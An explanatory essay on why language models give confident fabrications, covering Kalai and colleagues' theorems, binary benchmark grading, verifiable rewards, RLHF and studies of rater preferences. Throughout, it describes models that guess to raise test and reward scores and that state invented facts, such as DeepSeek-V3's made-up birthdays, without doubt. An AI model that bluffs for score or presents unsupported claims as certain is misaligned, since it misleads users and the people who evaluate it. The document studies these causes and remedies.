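# Training Rewards and Confident Fabrication in Language Models: Cause and Responsibility

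## What a confident fabrication is and how training can reward it

A language model is a program that produces text one piece at a time, following probabilities it has learned from a large body of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek run on these models. They answer many factual questions correctly, but they also produce plausible false statements, often in the same assured tone. Researchers call these statements hallucinations. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author and a researcher at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The prompt ended with "If you know, just respond with DD-MM." In three attempts, the model answered 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01. All three dates were wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

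The prompt left room for an abstention, which means declining to give a specific answer, for example by saying "I don't know". The model instead gave three incompatible dates, all wrong, and expressed no doubt about any of them. Such an answer is a confident fabrication, meaning a specific, plausible answer that shows no sign of doubt and that nothing in the model's training or the prompt supports. A fabrication can be correct by luck, but it is still unsupported. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's plain-language companion to the paper, points out that a random date has a 1-in-365 chance of being right.

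Hallucination is a wider term than confident fabrication and covers errors with different origins. Some come from the training text. If thousands of web pages repeat a popular misconception, a model can learn and repeat it, so the false answer has support in the training text, though the support is bad. Other errors occur when the model works out an answer. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 returned 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the word was in the prompt. They suspect this happens because models process text in chunks such as D/EEP/SEE/K rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out intermediate steps, spelled out the word and correctly answered 1.

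Lying differs from fabrication. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) uses "lie" only for cases where the model has the true answer and an explicit or implicit incentive to state a false one. DeepSeek-V3 could have lied about the birthday only if the model had contained the right date.

Repeating the question helps to tell these cases apart. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses "confabulation" for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that irrelevant details such as the random seed (the number that starts the program's random draws) change the answer. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib with identical instructions, a model sometimes names the right variant of a protein and sometimes a neighbouring one. A model that has learned a misconception from the web tends to give the same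 wrong answer each time. The test is rough, because the count of Ds also varied, and a model could in principle give the same invented date every time.

### Where an abstention can gain or lose in training

Developers build a chatbot in stages, starting with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a large corpus. At each point in a document, the training procedure adjusts the model to give more probability to the word that actually came next. The loss, which measures the model's error, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that word, so it is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for one in a hundred. Nobody labels the statements in the corpus true or false. As OpenAI puts it, the model sees only positive examples of fluent language.

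This procedure treats "I don't know" like any other phrase. Its probability rises where people wrote it in similar contexts and falls where they wrote something else. For birthdays, this favors giving a date over abstaining, because obituaries include dates and people rarely publish that they don't know someone's birthday.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but is not yet much of an assistant. The later stages are called post-training. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), notes on a lecture Kalai gave at MIT, lists reducing hallucinations among the important goals of post-training. So if post-training does favour fabrication, this is contrary to the developers' stated aim.

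Post-training commonly starts with fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good replies to sample questions, using the same next-word method as in pretraining. People write these replies or another model generates them. Fine-tuning encourages abstention if the examples include questions the model cannot answer, with "I don't know" as the reply, and discourages it if every example supplies an answer. The person who writes an example may also have looked up a fact that never appeared in the model's pretraining data. The model is then trained to give a specific answer, such as a date, that it has no basis for, even though every example is true.

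The next step usually uses preference data, which record which of two or more answers a rater judged better. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, on these data to predict the raters' choices. In the usual set-up, it gives each answer a score, and if two answers score a and b, the predicted chance that a rater picks the first is 1/(1 + e^(b − a)). Suppose raters choose "I don't know" over a confident date in 30 of 100 comparisons. A reward model that fits those choices scores "I don't know" about 0.85 lower than the date. If raters choose "I don't know" in 70 of 100, it scores about 0.85 higher than the date.

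Reinforcement learning then changes the model to raise that score, which serves as the reward. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). (A shortcut called direct preference optimization trains on the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model.) In this kind of training, whether an abstention is rewarded depends on the raters and on what they could check. A rater who can't verify the birthday has only a specific date and a refusal to compare.

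For mathematics, code and other questions whose answers a program can check, developers can replace raters with a verifiable reward, which the model earns when its final answer passes the check. *F-GRPO* (2026) describes the standard form. For each question, the trainer samples a group of attempts and gives each correct one a higher reward, typically 1, and every other attempt a lower one, either 0 or −1.

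An abstention is not a correct answer, so it gets the lower value. Setting that value to −1 instead of 0 doesn't make abstaining better than bluffing, because "I don't know" and a wrong answer both score −1. Reinforcement learning shifts the model towards the attempts that scored better than the rest of their group. If seven attempts at a question abstain and one guesses the right answer by luck, training makes that answer more likely. It may also strengthen a general habit of guessing without evidence. How far such a habit would carry over from algebra to birthdays is an empirical question.

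The obvious fix is to give abstention its own reward. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) does this with a ternary reward of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one, and an adjustable value for "I don't know". If that value is 0, abstaining has a higher expected reward than answering whenever the chance of being right is below one half. This break-even probability is the confidence threshold. If the value is −1, the scheme has only two reward values, and abstention again earns the same as an error.

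### Calibration

A threshold is useful only if the model's confidence indicates how likely its answers are to be correct. Calibration is the agreement between that confidence and how often the model is right. Suppose a model gives each of 100 answers an 80% chance of being correct. If 80 are correct, the model is calibrated on that set, and if 55 are, it is overconfident by 25 percentage points. Kalai and colleagues borrow an older comparison with weather forecasting, in which it rains on about 30% of the days when a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain.

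A model can be well calibrated without being accurate. If it assigns 10% confidence to each of 100 answers and gets 10 right, it is perfectly calibrated but nearly useless. OpenAI points out that knowing more can also make calibration harder. Asked a question in Māori, a small model that knows no Māori can simply abstain, while a model that knows a little has to estimate whether it knows enough to answer.

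Calibration alone does not prevent fabrication either. A calibrated model with no information about Kalai's birthday would assign each date in the calendar an equal probability, roughly 0.27%. If the software then picks one date at random and prints it without qualification, the user reads a flat assertion that conveys none of the model's uncertainty, even though the model's probabilities were as good as they could be.

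For this reason, it matters how a study measures confidence. It can read the probabilities the model assigns to words, ask the model to state a percentage, or record whether the model answers at all. Kalai and colleagues propose a version of the third method called behavioral calibration, in which the prompt states a confidence threshold and the model should answer above it and abstain below it. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) call a test an open rubric if its prompt tells the model how errors and abstentions will be scored. Most tests are closed, meaning the model gets the question but not the scoring rules.

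### Three claims that often pass for one

Researchers often blame fabrication on incentives. The abstract of the 2025 paper attributes hallucination to "training and evaluation procedures" that reward guessing, meaning giving a specific answer that is unlikely to be right. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper on measuring uncertainty, reports a common explanation that training objectives reward fluent answers over abstaining when uncertain. Others point to raters who like a confident tone. These are separate claims, and evidence for one may not bear on the others.

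The easiest claim to check is that benchmarks reward guessing. A benchmark is a standard set of test questions that developers use to compare models. Many use binary grading, which gives one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, including abstention, so a guess can raise a model's score but never lower it. An outsider can check the claim by reading the grading rules of the benchmarks that developers care about and counting how many give credit for "I don't know".

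A benchmark that rewards guessing doesn't show that training rewards it too, since a company could report its results on a binary benchmark and train with a ternary reward. Direct evidence would be the reward functions and training data behind a given model, which companies seldom publish in full. Without them, a researcher can train copies of an open model that differ only in the reward and compare how often each fabricates. This experiment can show how a reward affects fabrication, but not how any company trained its model.

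An indirect argument links the first claim to the second. OpenAI concedes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations", but developers act on the scores. Kalai and colleagues argue in the 2026 paper that developers in effect optimize benchmark scores throughout development, through their choices of data, architectures and algorithms. A team that releases the more accurate of two candidate versions may be selecting the one that guesses more readily, even if no reward function used the benchmark. Supporting this argument would require records of how teams chose between versions, not just the benchmarks' marking rules.

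Testing the claim that human raters reward confidence requires an experiment on people. Raters would choose between two answers that match in content and length and differ only in how sure they sound, and the experimenter would know whether the answers are correct. The wrong answers matter most, because it is sensible to prefer a plain correct answer to a hedged correct one. The claim depends on raters preferring a plain wrong answer to "I don't know". Even a strong result wouldn't show whether the reward model learns the preference, or whether training on its scores makes the assistant fabricate more.

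Even if all three claims are true, the reward might explain little of the confident fabrication users see. A model may already state birthdays confidently after pretraining, before any reward training. Separating the effects of pretraining and reward training requires comparing the same model before and after reward training.

### What "responsible" can mean

Calling a reward "responsible" for a false answer may mean that the reward caused the answer, that someone deserves blame for it, or that someone must pay for the damage. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, separate these meanings using distinctions from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. The distinctions matter in a case that Horokh and Rizzo mention. An invented birthday may do no harm in casual use, but it could do a great deal in a hospital where staff need the date to verify a patient's treatment.

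Causal responsibility is the loosest sense of responsibility. Porter and colleagues adopt a test under which a cause is a necessary element in a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. It need not be the only cause, the main cause or a person. The reward, the absence of the right date from the training text, and the hospital's reliance on a chatbot could all be causes at once.

Blame requires more than being a cause. The person or institution must also have been able to choose otherwise and to foresee the consequences, and must have fallen short of a moral duty or of the care people owe one another. Porter and colleagues exclude AI systems from blame in this sense because such systems cannot choose not to act as they do. They include institutions because people make an institution's choices.

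The conditions for legal liability vary with the branch of law. Negligence means failing to take the care that a reasonable person or firm in the same position would take. A claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm falls within the scope of the duty. Strict product liability can make a producer pay for harm caused by a defective product without proof of carelessness. One kind of defect is a design defect, which is a flaw in the product's design rather than a fault in making a single unit.

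Blame and the duty to pay can therefore fall on different parties, or on nobody. An employer may have to pay for an employee's negligence without having done anything blameworthy. A developer who knowingly chose a reward that favours bluffing might deserve blame but owe nothing, if the only person who saw the invented birthday was just curious and wasn't harmed by the error.

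## What the mathematics of scoring shows

Kalai and colleagues released their argument as a preprint in September 2025, and *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026. They argue that a model fitted closely to a perfectly truthful corpus in pretraining will still generate some falsehoods. They also argue that the usual way of scoring tests makes guessing the best policy for a model that is unsure. Both arguments are mostly deductions from assumptions, so their bearing on real chatbots depends on how well those assumptions fit.

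### Producing a statement is harder than judging one

A language model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no false claims, and neither does one that only recites sentences from a truthful corpus. A theorem therefore can't prove that every language model must hallucinate, and has to show instead what a model gives up by not hallucinating.

Kalai and colleagues find this by comparing generation with the seemingly easier task of judging whether a statement is valid. They divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones, which includes abstentions, and a set E of errors, and they assume that the training text contains only valid statements. They imagine a test in which half the items come from the training distribution and half are picked uniformly at random from E. Any language model can serve as the judge, because it assigns a probability to every statement. A statement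 counts as valid if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and as an error otherwise.

The main theorem connects the two tasks:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the chance that a statement the model generates is false, and the misclassification rate is the share of test items it judges wrongly. The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with a birthday, which has 364 wrong dates for each right one. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration on the statements to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E| each. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives those statements and their total probability in the training distribution.

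The factor of 2 comes from the mistakes on each side of the threshold. Suppose the model gives a false statement a probability above 1/|E|. The judge wrongly passes it, which adds 1/(2|E|) to the misclassification rate because errors make up half the test. But the model also generates that statement with a probability above 1/|E|, which adds at least twice as much to the generation error rate.

The valid statements below the threshold have some total probability in the training distribution, and half of that total counts toward the misclassification rate. A calibrated model assigns about the same total probability to statements below the threshold. Very little of that can go to valid statements, because there are at most |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|, so the rest must go to errors.

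The bound can be very close to the model's actual error rate. Suppose a person's birthday never appeared in training and the model has to name a date. A calibrated model gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365, which is just below the threshold of 1/364. The judge therefore rejects every date, including the right one, and is wrong on the half of the test where the date is correct. The bound is then 2 × 1/2 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also about 99.7%.

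Horokh and Rizzo check the formula against models that never err. For a model that always says "I don't know", only that phrase lies above the threshold. The model gives it a probability of 1 and the training text gives it far less, so δ is close to 1 and the bound does not require the model to make any errors. The bound also allows a model that only recites a finite corpus to make no errors, for a similar reason. That model puts all its probability on statements in the corpus, whereas the training distribution gives some to statements missing from it.

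Pretraining works against both escapes. If a model gives its high-probability statements 70% of the total probability when their true share is 80%, scaling those probabilities up slightly and the rest down would lower the loss. Any training procedure that can make this adjustment will keep making it until the gap closes. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the slope of the loss with respect to this scaling, so it is zero at any minimum of the loss. As evidence that this happens in practice, their preprint reprints OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the pretrained model was well calibrated and that the same model was less so after reinforcement learning.

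"Calibration" here refers to whether a model produces certain text as often as that text occurs in the corpus, not whether its confidence matches how often it is right. If a chatbot answers "I don't know" about every birthday it has not seen, but the corpus usually gives a date in such places, the chatbot is badly calibrated in this sense, even if its confidence matches its accuracy perfectly. This is why Kalai and colleagues can write that a well-aligned model should be poorly calibrated.

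### Facts that appear only once

The theorem becomes more concrete for facts that follow no pattern. Kalai and Vempala proved a result of this kind in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024) for models that generate statements without a prompt and never abstain. The newer version adds prompts and abstentions. It assumes that each question has one correct answer, drawn at random and independently of the others, and that there is only one way to write it.

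A singleton is a question whose answer appears exactly once in the training data. The singleton rate is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples. With a probability of at least 99%, the error rate of any model trained on such data is at least the singleton rate minus some correction terms. Kalai and colleagues give the example that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the pretraining data, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. Models rarely get Einstein's birthday or the capital of France wrong, because those facts appear many times in the training data.

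Singletons, the facts that appear only once in the corpus, are a way to estimate how much the corpus left out, which nobody can count directly. Using them this way does not imply that models fail on the singletons themselves. The idea goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a sample of 1,000 statements about birthdays includes 200 people who come up only once. Then there is roughly a 20% chance that the next statement from the same source will be about someone who has not come up at all. The model has no basis for answering questions about those people's birthdays. The proof in the supplement by Kalai and colleagues uses this fact directly. Since training can't depend on an answer that never appeared, one can imagine drawing the missing birthdays at random after training has finished.

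The supplement also describes a calibrated model that memorises every answer in its training data, including singletons, and picks a random date when it answers about anyone else. For a large corpus, its error rate is at most about the singleton rate, so the lower bound can't be raised much.

For small samples, though, the correction terms matter. They are δ, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, and 2 divided by the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. For a calibrated model trained on a billion examples about birthdays, with a singleton rate of 20%, they reduce the guaranteed minimum error rate to about 19%. With a million examples the minimum falls below 8%, and with ten thousand there is no guaranteed minimum.

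Adding "I don't know" to the corpus helps less than one might expect. Abstentions lower the singleton rate because they count as training examples but not as singletons. But a calibrated model abstains as often as the corpus does for that kind of question, instead of abstaining only on the questions it can't answer. If the corpus gives a date in 95% of the passages where someone's birthday could appear, the model will tend to give a date 95% of the time.

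The other assumptions are that the corpus contains no errors and that users' questions resemble the training data. Neither is realistic, and Kalai and colleagues argue that dropping them would only raise the error rate. Dropping the assumption that answers are independent, however, can lower it. A model that has read the birthday of someone's twin can infer that person's birthday, and the bound weakens wherever facts follow a pattern.

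The singleton rate also does not account for some fabrications. Books and articles usually get many mentions, on publication lists and in other people's references, so few of them should be singletons. Yet chatbots have been well known for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model itself may be a poor fit for this kind of information, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. They illustrate poor fit with an old kind of language model that predicts each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", the model makes the same prediction for both because their last two words are the same, although the first should end with "her mind" and the second with "his mind". If the two prompts are equally common and those are the only completions, the model is wrong at least half the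 time, however much text it trains on.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Kalai and colleagues say in the preprint that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, so they reject reading the theorem as proof that chatbots will always make things up. Their counterexample is a program that uses a question-and-answer database and a calculator to answer what it can, and otherwise says "I don't know". It never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated as a model of ordinary text. Santosh Vempala, a co-author, said in a December 2025 talk that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero.

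In the first half of the argument, the errors come from imitating text that is full of specific facts. The pretraining loss contains no reward for answering, and the errors would appear even if nobody graded the model.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, ask whether giving up calibration is enough to avoid hallucination. They work in Kalai and Vempala's 2024 framework and replace calibration with a simpler property called innovation, which is the probability a model gives to statements that were not in its training data. A calibrated model with a large gap in its training data must innovate. Any model that innovates will, with high probability, hallucinate, and any model that hallucinates must have innovated, because every statement in the training data is true by assumption.

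The framework assumes that true statements are rare and that the model can't tell which unseen statements are true. If one unseen statement in a thousand is true and a model puts 10% of its probability on unseen statements, on average 9.99% of its output is false. A model that fits the corpus poorly still produces false statements unless it also stops producing new ones. Das and Srivastava also show that a larger corpus alone can't remove the problem while innovation continues. Under the same assumptions, the 2024 bound becomes uninformative once the corpus is large enough.

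This fits with the way to avoid fabrication that Kalai and colleagues describe, because a chatbot that gives a stock "I don't know" is not innovating. But the assumption about unseen statements is very strong. A model that has learned arithmetic can produce a correct sum that appears nowhere in its corpus, yet this framework treats that sum as no more likely to be true than any other unseen string. The result works well for birthdays and telephone numbers but is of little use for facts that a model can work out.

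### Why guessing wins under binary grading

Post-training may be able to remove these errors, and Kalai and colleagues point to the way tests are scored to explain why it hasn't. They call a grader binary if it scores every answer either 1 or 0, gives at least one answer 1, and gives every abstention 0. Under such a grader, abstaining is never the best choice, whatever the model believes about the answer.

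The proof starts from a finite list of possible answers, at least one of which is correct. The probabilities that the model assigns to each answer being correct must add up to at least 1, so they can't all be zero, and at least one answer has some chance of being right. Giving that answer has an expected score equal to its chance of being right, which is above zero, while abstaining always scores zero.

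This holds for any model, with or without a search engine, however little it knows. But it depends on the definition of a binary grader. Some tests include questions for which "I don't know" is the correct answer. Kalai and colleagues mention one that describes a Christian and a Muslim seen fleeing from a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb. The proof doesn't apply to such questions, because abstaining earns the point.

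The result also gives the direction of the incentive but not its size. A random guess at a birthday adds 1/365 of a point on average, so a model that guesses on 1,000 unknown birthdays gains about 3 points. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions with four options, blind guessing gains about 250. The incentive to guess is therefore strong on multiple-choice tests and almost zero on the open question about Kalai's birthday. Binary grading could explain invented birthdays only if a habit of guessing that is rewarded on multiple-choice questions spread to open ones.

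The proof also doesn't cover tone. "7 March, but I'm really not sure" still gives an answer, so a grader that checks only the date would mark it the same as a flat "7 March". The proof explains why a model should name a date to maximize its score, but the lack of doubt in a confident fabrication needs another explanation. Kalai and colleagues say that binary tests give no credit to answers that express uncertainty properly. This is true of a plain "I don't know" and of a vague answer such as "sometime in autumn", but not necessarily of a specific guess with a warning attached.

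### What an error should cost

The classic remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L, and the model has a probability p of being right. Answering then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p)L

The expected score from answering is positive when p is greater than L/(1 + L), which is the confidence threshold t. Solving for the penalty gives L = t/(1 − t), so thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90% require penalties of 1, 3 and 9, respectively.

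The preprint mistakenly gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold. A penalty of 2 makes answering worthwhile from about 67% confidence. The *Nature* version has the correct value of 3.

A made-up test of 100 questions shows how much the penalty matters. A model can answer 40 correctly and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the other 60 correctly. If it always answers, it gets 52 right and 48 wrong on average. If it abstains on the 60, it gets 40 right and none wrong.

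| Penalty per error | Confidence threshold | Score if it always answers | Score if it abstains on 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 52 | 40 |
| 0.25 | 20% | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 50% | 4 | 40 |
| 3 | 75% | −92 | 40 |
| 9 | 90% | −380 | 40 |

The version that bluffs scores 12 points higher than the other when there is no penalty for wrong answers, and 36 points lower when the penalty is 1. The two tie at a penalty of 0.25, where the threshold equals the 20% chance of guessing right.

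An examiner can create the same incentives by giving partial credit for abstaining and none for errors. If abstaining earns t, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. Kalai and colleagues prefer this version because it is easier to explain. If abstaining earns 75% credit, a test-taker should answer only when more than 75% sure. The two schemes produce different scores but the same ranking, because subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t converts this scheme into the other.

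The American SAT penalized wrong answers for years, and Indian entrance exams have done so too. Kalai and colleagues propose two changes to how AI researchers apply such penalties. The first is an open rubric, which states the scoring rule in the prompt. The second is to add such rules to the mainstream benchmarks that developers already compete on, since developers can easily ignore a separate hallucination test.

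It makes sense to state the penalty for a wrong answer in the prompt because the harm an error does depends on the situation. A wrong guess about what an acronym stands for is a nuisance, but a wrong figure for the weight limit of a lift could kill someone. If the test hides its penalty, a cautious model scores best under one penalty and a bold model under another, and developers can keep arguing about which penalty is fair. If the prompt states the penalty, one model can do best under all of them by adjusting how readily it answers. The exact number then matters much less, and an examiner could choose it at random.

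*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) applies the same formula to products that look up documents before they answer. It subtracts 4 points for each error, so answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above 80%. The products see the question but not the scoring rule, so the test measures how they behave as sold, whereas a test that discloses its rule measures whether a model can follow it.

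The main weakness of the open-rubric proposal is that people who ask a chatbot about a birthday don't tell it how bad an error would be for them. Kalai and colleagues concede that hidden rules are closer to real use for this reason. A model could learn to abstain whenever the prompt mentions penalties and keep giving confident guesses everywhere else. It would score very well on open-rubric tests, but most users would see no difference.

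### When confidence can't separate facts from fabrications

The penalty formula takes the model's confidence as given. If a model assigns 95% confidence to a false date, a penalty of 9 won't stop it from answering. In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) argue that we should expect confident errors like this from a model with limited memory, even after ideal training on perfect data.

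One analysis treats a model as a device that stores a list of true facts and then rates its confidence that any given claim is on the list. The facts are random, so there is no pattern to exploit, and true claims are rare among plausible ones. Every claim not on the list counts as false. Missing knowledge therefore can't explain the model's errors, since an ideal model could reject every claim it had not stored.

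Guo and Li prove that when a model is short of memory and training measures error by the standard logarithmic loss, the best solution gives every true fact the same high confidence. It gives most false claims zero confidence and the rest the same high confidence as the facts. Forgetting some facts, or becoming unsure about all of them, would use the memory less efficiently. With b bits of memory per fact, the fraction of false claims that receive high confidence is 1/2^b, which is a quarter at two bits and about one in a thousand at ten. Since each person has 364 wrong birthdays, even ten bits would leave roughly one convincing false date for every three people.

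No confidence threshold can filter out these false claims, because any threshold that lets the facts through also lets them through. For yes-or-no decisions in general, a stricter rule can reduce false claims only if the model also rejects more true ones or uses more memory. In the limit of a vast number of possible claims, rejecting every false one would take unlimited memory, unless the model rejects everything. The database in Kalai and colleagues' counterexample is consistent with this, since it is reliable because it stores every entry in full.

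Guo and Li tested the prediction on small networks that they trained to recognise 15,145 random strings of letters. As predicted, the networks gave some false strings the same high confidence as the true ones. The pattern also held when they fine-tuned a pretrained model, Qwen3.5-2B, on 10,000 invented ID numbers or real ISBNs. In both experiments, though, the model judged a claim it was given, whereas a chatbot asked for a birthday has to produce the claim itself.

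The result means that, with a fixed amount of memory, no reward can give a model full recall without fabrication, but the choice of objective still matters. In the small networks, putting more weight on recognising true facts made the network accept far more false ones. An objective that pushes a model to recall everything increases fabrication, while one that punishes errors reduces it but makes the model abstain more often. Letting the model look facts up avoids the limit, since the facts no longer have to fit inside the model.

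### Ten benchmarks, nine of them binary

To find out how common binary grading is, Kalai and colleagues looked at four popular leaderboards in June 2025. Two of them, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, combine existing tests. The other two, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, are tests with leaderboards of their own. Together they cover ten benchmarks, of which nine use binary grading and give nothing for "I don't know":

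- GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR are multiple-choice tests.
- BIG-Bench Hard mixes multiple choice with questions that need an exact match.
- Omni-MATH and the hardest level of MATH compare the final answer with a reference solution.
- IFEval checks whether the model followed instructions, such as avoiding commas.
- SWE-bench runs tests on a software patch.
- Humanity's Last Exam has expert questions, some of them multiple-choice.

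The exception is WildBench, in which another language model rates replies to real users on a scale from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets a 3 or 4, while a fair reply with some factual errors or hallucinations can get a 5 or 6. A model that says "I don't know" could therefore still score lower than one that makes up part of its answer.

The survey directly supports the claim that leading benchmarks reward guessing, but it covers a small sample of benchmarks, which Kalai and colleagues chose for their influence. It also dates from mid-2025, and the Open LLM Leaderboard stopped updating that year. HELM contains hundreds of other tests, a few of which give credit for "I don't know". Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration error alongside accuracy, but Kalai and colleagues point out that calibration error is a poor measure of hallucination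 because a well-calibrated model can still be wrong every time.

The sample also contains few examples of the kind of question that leads models to invent birthdays. Several of the tests cover mathematics, code or following instructions. The multiple-choice tests have no "I don't know" option, so a model can't abstain within the format. They show that guessing raises scores, but a model answering them has no occasion to invent a name or a date.

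### From a test score to a training reward

Kalai and colleagues link the survey to chatbots' behaviour only by claiming that developers in effect optimize benchmark scores, and they offer little evidence for that claim. They note that Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro included GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, and that OpenAI has published results on many of the same tests. This shows that companies care enough about these scores to advertise them, but not that a company ever picked a model that bluffs over one that abstains. Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI and may well have seen such decisions, but they document none in the paper.

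Other facts in the same paper suggest that developers pursue more than accuracy. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. In 2026 Anthropic reported a "net score" that subtracts a point for each error. OpenAI also released GPT-5-mini, which is slightly less accurate than the older o4-mini on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, but makes far fewer errors because it abstains more. A company that cared only about accuracy on that test would have had a reason not to release it. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models. These facts don't refute their argument, since binary scores might have slowed the improvement without stopping it. In their experiment on SimpleQA, a simple check that reduced errors also reduced accuracy in all four models they tried,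 so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it.

The strength of the effect depends on whether the score is used to train the model or only to choose between finished candidates. A verifiable reward on test-like questions has the same form as a binary grader, so the proof applies to training itself. The effect is much weaker in selection, because a team with five candidates can't get a model that guesses more than all five already do. The score may also barely separate the candidates. On a thousand questions about birthdays neither knows, a candidate that guesses would score about 3 points higher than one that doesn't, and other differences between the two could easily hide that gap.

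*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cautions that an incorrect answer need not come from guessing. The model may be repeating a common misconception, or it may have given a valid answer that the answer key leaves out. In Guo and Li's account, the model can also be as confident in a false claim as in a true one. It would then answer wrongly even under a scoring rule that penalizes errors heavily, and its mistake would look just like a bluff.

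*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument from benchmarks to reward models. If a reward model scores long, confident answers above accurate ones, training on those scores will push the assistant towards detailed fabrications. This would explain the confident tone as well as the guess, whereas the proof about binary grading explains only the guess. Mathematically, the argument is little more than a restatement of what reinforcement learning does. Its conclusion depends on whether reward models do favour confidence over accuracy, which can only be settled with data on what human raters choose.

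## What human raters and reward models prefer

Preference training pushes a model towards confident fabrication only if the reward model scores a confident wrong answer above an honest "I don't know". Whether it does, and how strong the effect is, depends on which answers raters prefer and how the training procedure turns those preferences into numbers.

### From a choice to a reward

The Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians devised for ranking things from paired comparisons, is the usual way to predict which of two answers a rater will choose. If the answers score a and b, the predicted probability that the rater chooses the first is 1/(1 + e^(b − a)), which depends only on the difference between the scores. The usual training loss for one comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability the formula assigned to the answer the rater chose (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024, *Taming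 Overconfidence in LLMs*). If raters choose a plain answer over a hedged one in 55 of 100 comparisons where nothing else differs, the average loss is lowest when plain answers score ln(55/45), or about 0.20, above hedged ones.

That sounds harmless. An assistant that copied the raters would still hedge in 45% of such cases. But reinforcement learning looks for the highest score instead of copying proportions, and a hedge costs 0.20 every time. The main brake is a penalty that developers usually subtract when the model's answers drift away from those of the starting model. If the penalty has weight β, the best trade-off multiplies the starting odds of a plain answer by e^(gap/β). With β at 0.1, that is the raters' odds raised to the tenth power. For a model that starts out hedging half the time, the arithmetic looks like this:

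| Raters who choose the plain answer | Score gap | Answers still hedged at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.08 | 31% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 12% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 1.7% |
| 70% | 0.85 | 0.02% |

Real training usually stops short of this optimum, and β can be larger or smaller. The table still shows why a bias that looks trivial in the data can become significant in the assistant.

Abstention needs a slightly different calculation, because the alternative is an answer that may be right or wrong. Suppose raters choose a correct date over "I don't know" in 90 of 100 comparisons, and choose "I don't know" over a wrong date in 70 of 100. If "I don't know" scores zero, a reward model that reproduces those choices gives a correct date 2.20 and a wrong one −0.85, so answering has the higher expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 28%. Preference data therefore imply a confidence threshold,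 much as a marking scheme does. If the raters can't check dates and choose any date over "I don't know" in 55 of 100 comparisons, right and wrong dates both score 0.20, and answering always scores higher than abstaining, however little the model knows.

### What raters chose

The best-known studies of raters date from 2023 and 2024 and cover models that developers have since replaced. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) searched four public datasets of paired comparisons for "weakeners", such as "I'm not sure", and "strengtheners", such as "I'm certain". Weakeners appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. In direct comparisons, annotators preferred texts with weakeners 9% less often than plain texts. If that means they chose the plain text roughly 54.5% of the time and the text with weakeners 45.5%, the score gap is 0.18, close to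 the value in the second row of the table.

The annotators did not favor emphatic certainty, though. Strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%). Answers with no marker did best, and readers seem to take such answers as confident. In another part of the study, Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people in the United States hard questions about capital cities, along with the opening words of an AI agent's reply. The participants relied on the agent nearly 90% of the time, whether the reply began with a strengthener or a plain statement. When it began with a weakener, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. A plain "7 March" may thus convey as much certainty as "I'm certain it's 7 March".

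It's harder to say whether the annotators were making a mistake, because the datasets didn't hold correctness fixed and the hedged answers may have been worse. When Zhou and colleagues tested GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude models on multiple-choice questions, answers with weakeners were right 32% of the time and answers with strengtheners 53%. A rater who marks down hedges would therefore often be marking down errors. People can also be irritated by an answer qualified with "I think it's" and still be glad when a model that doesn't know the answer says "I don't know" instead of giving one.

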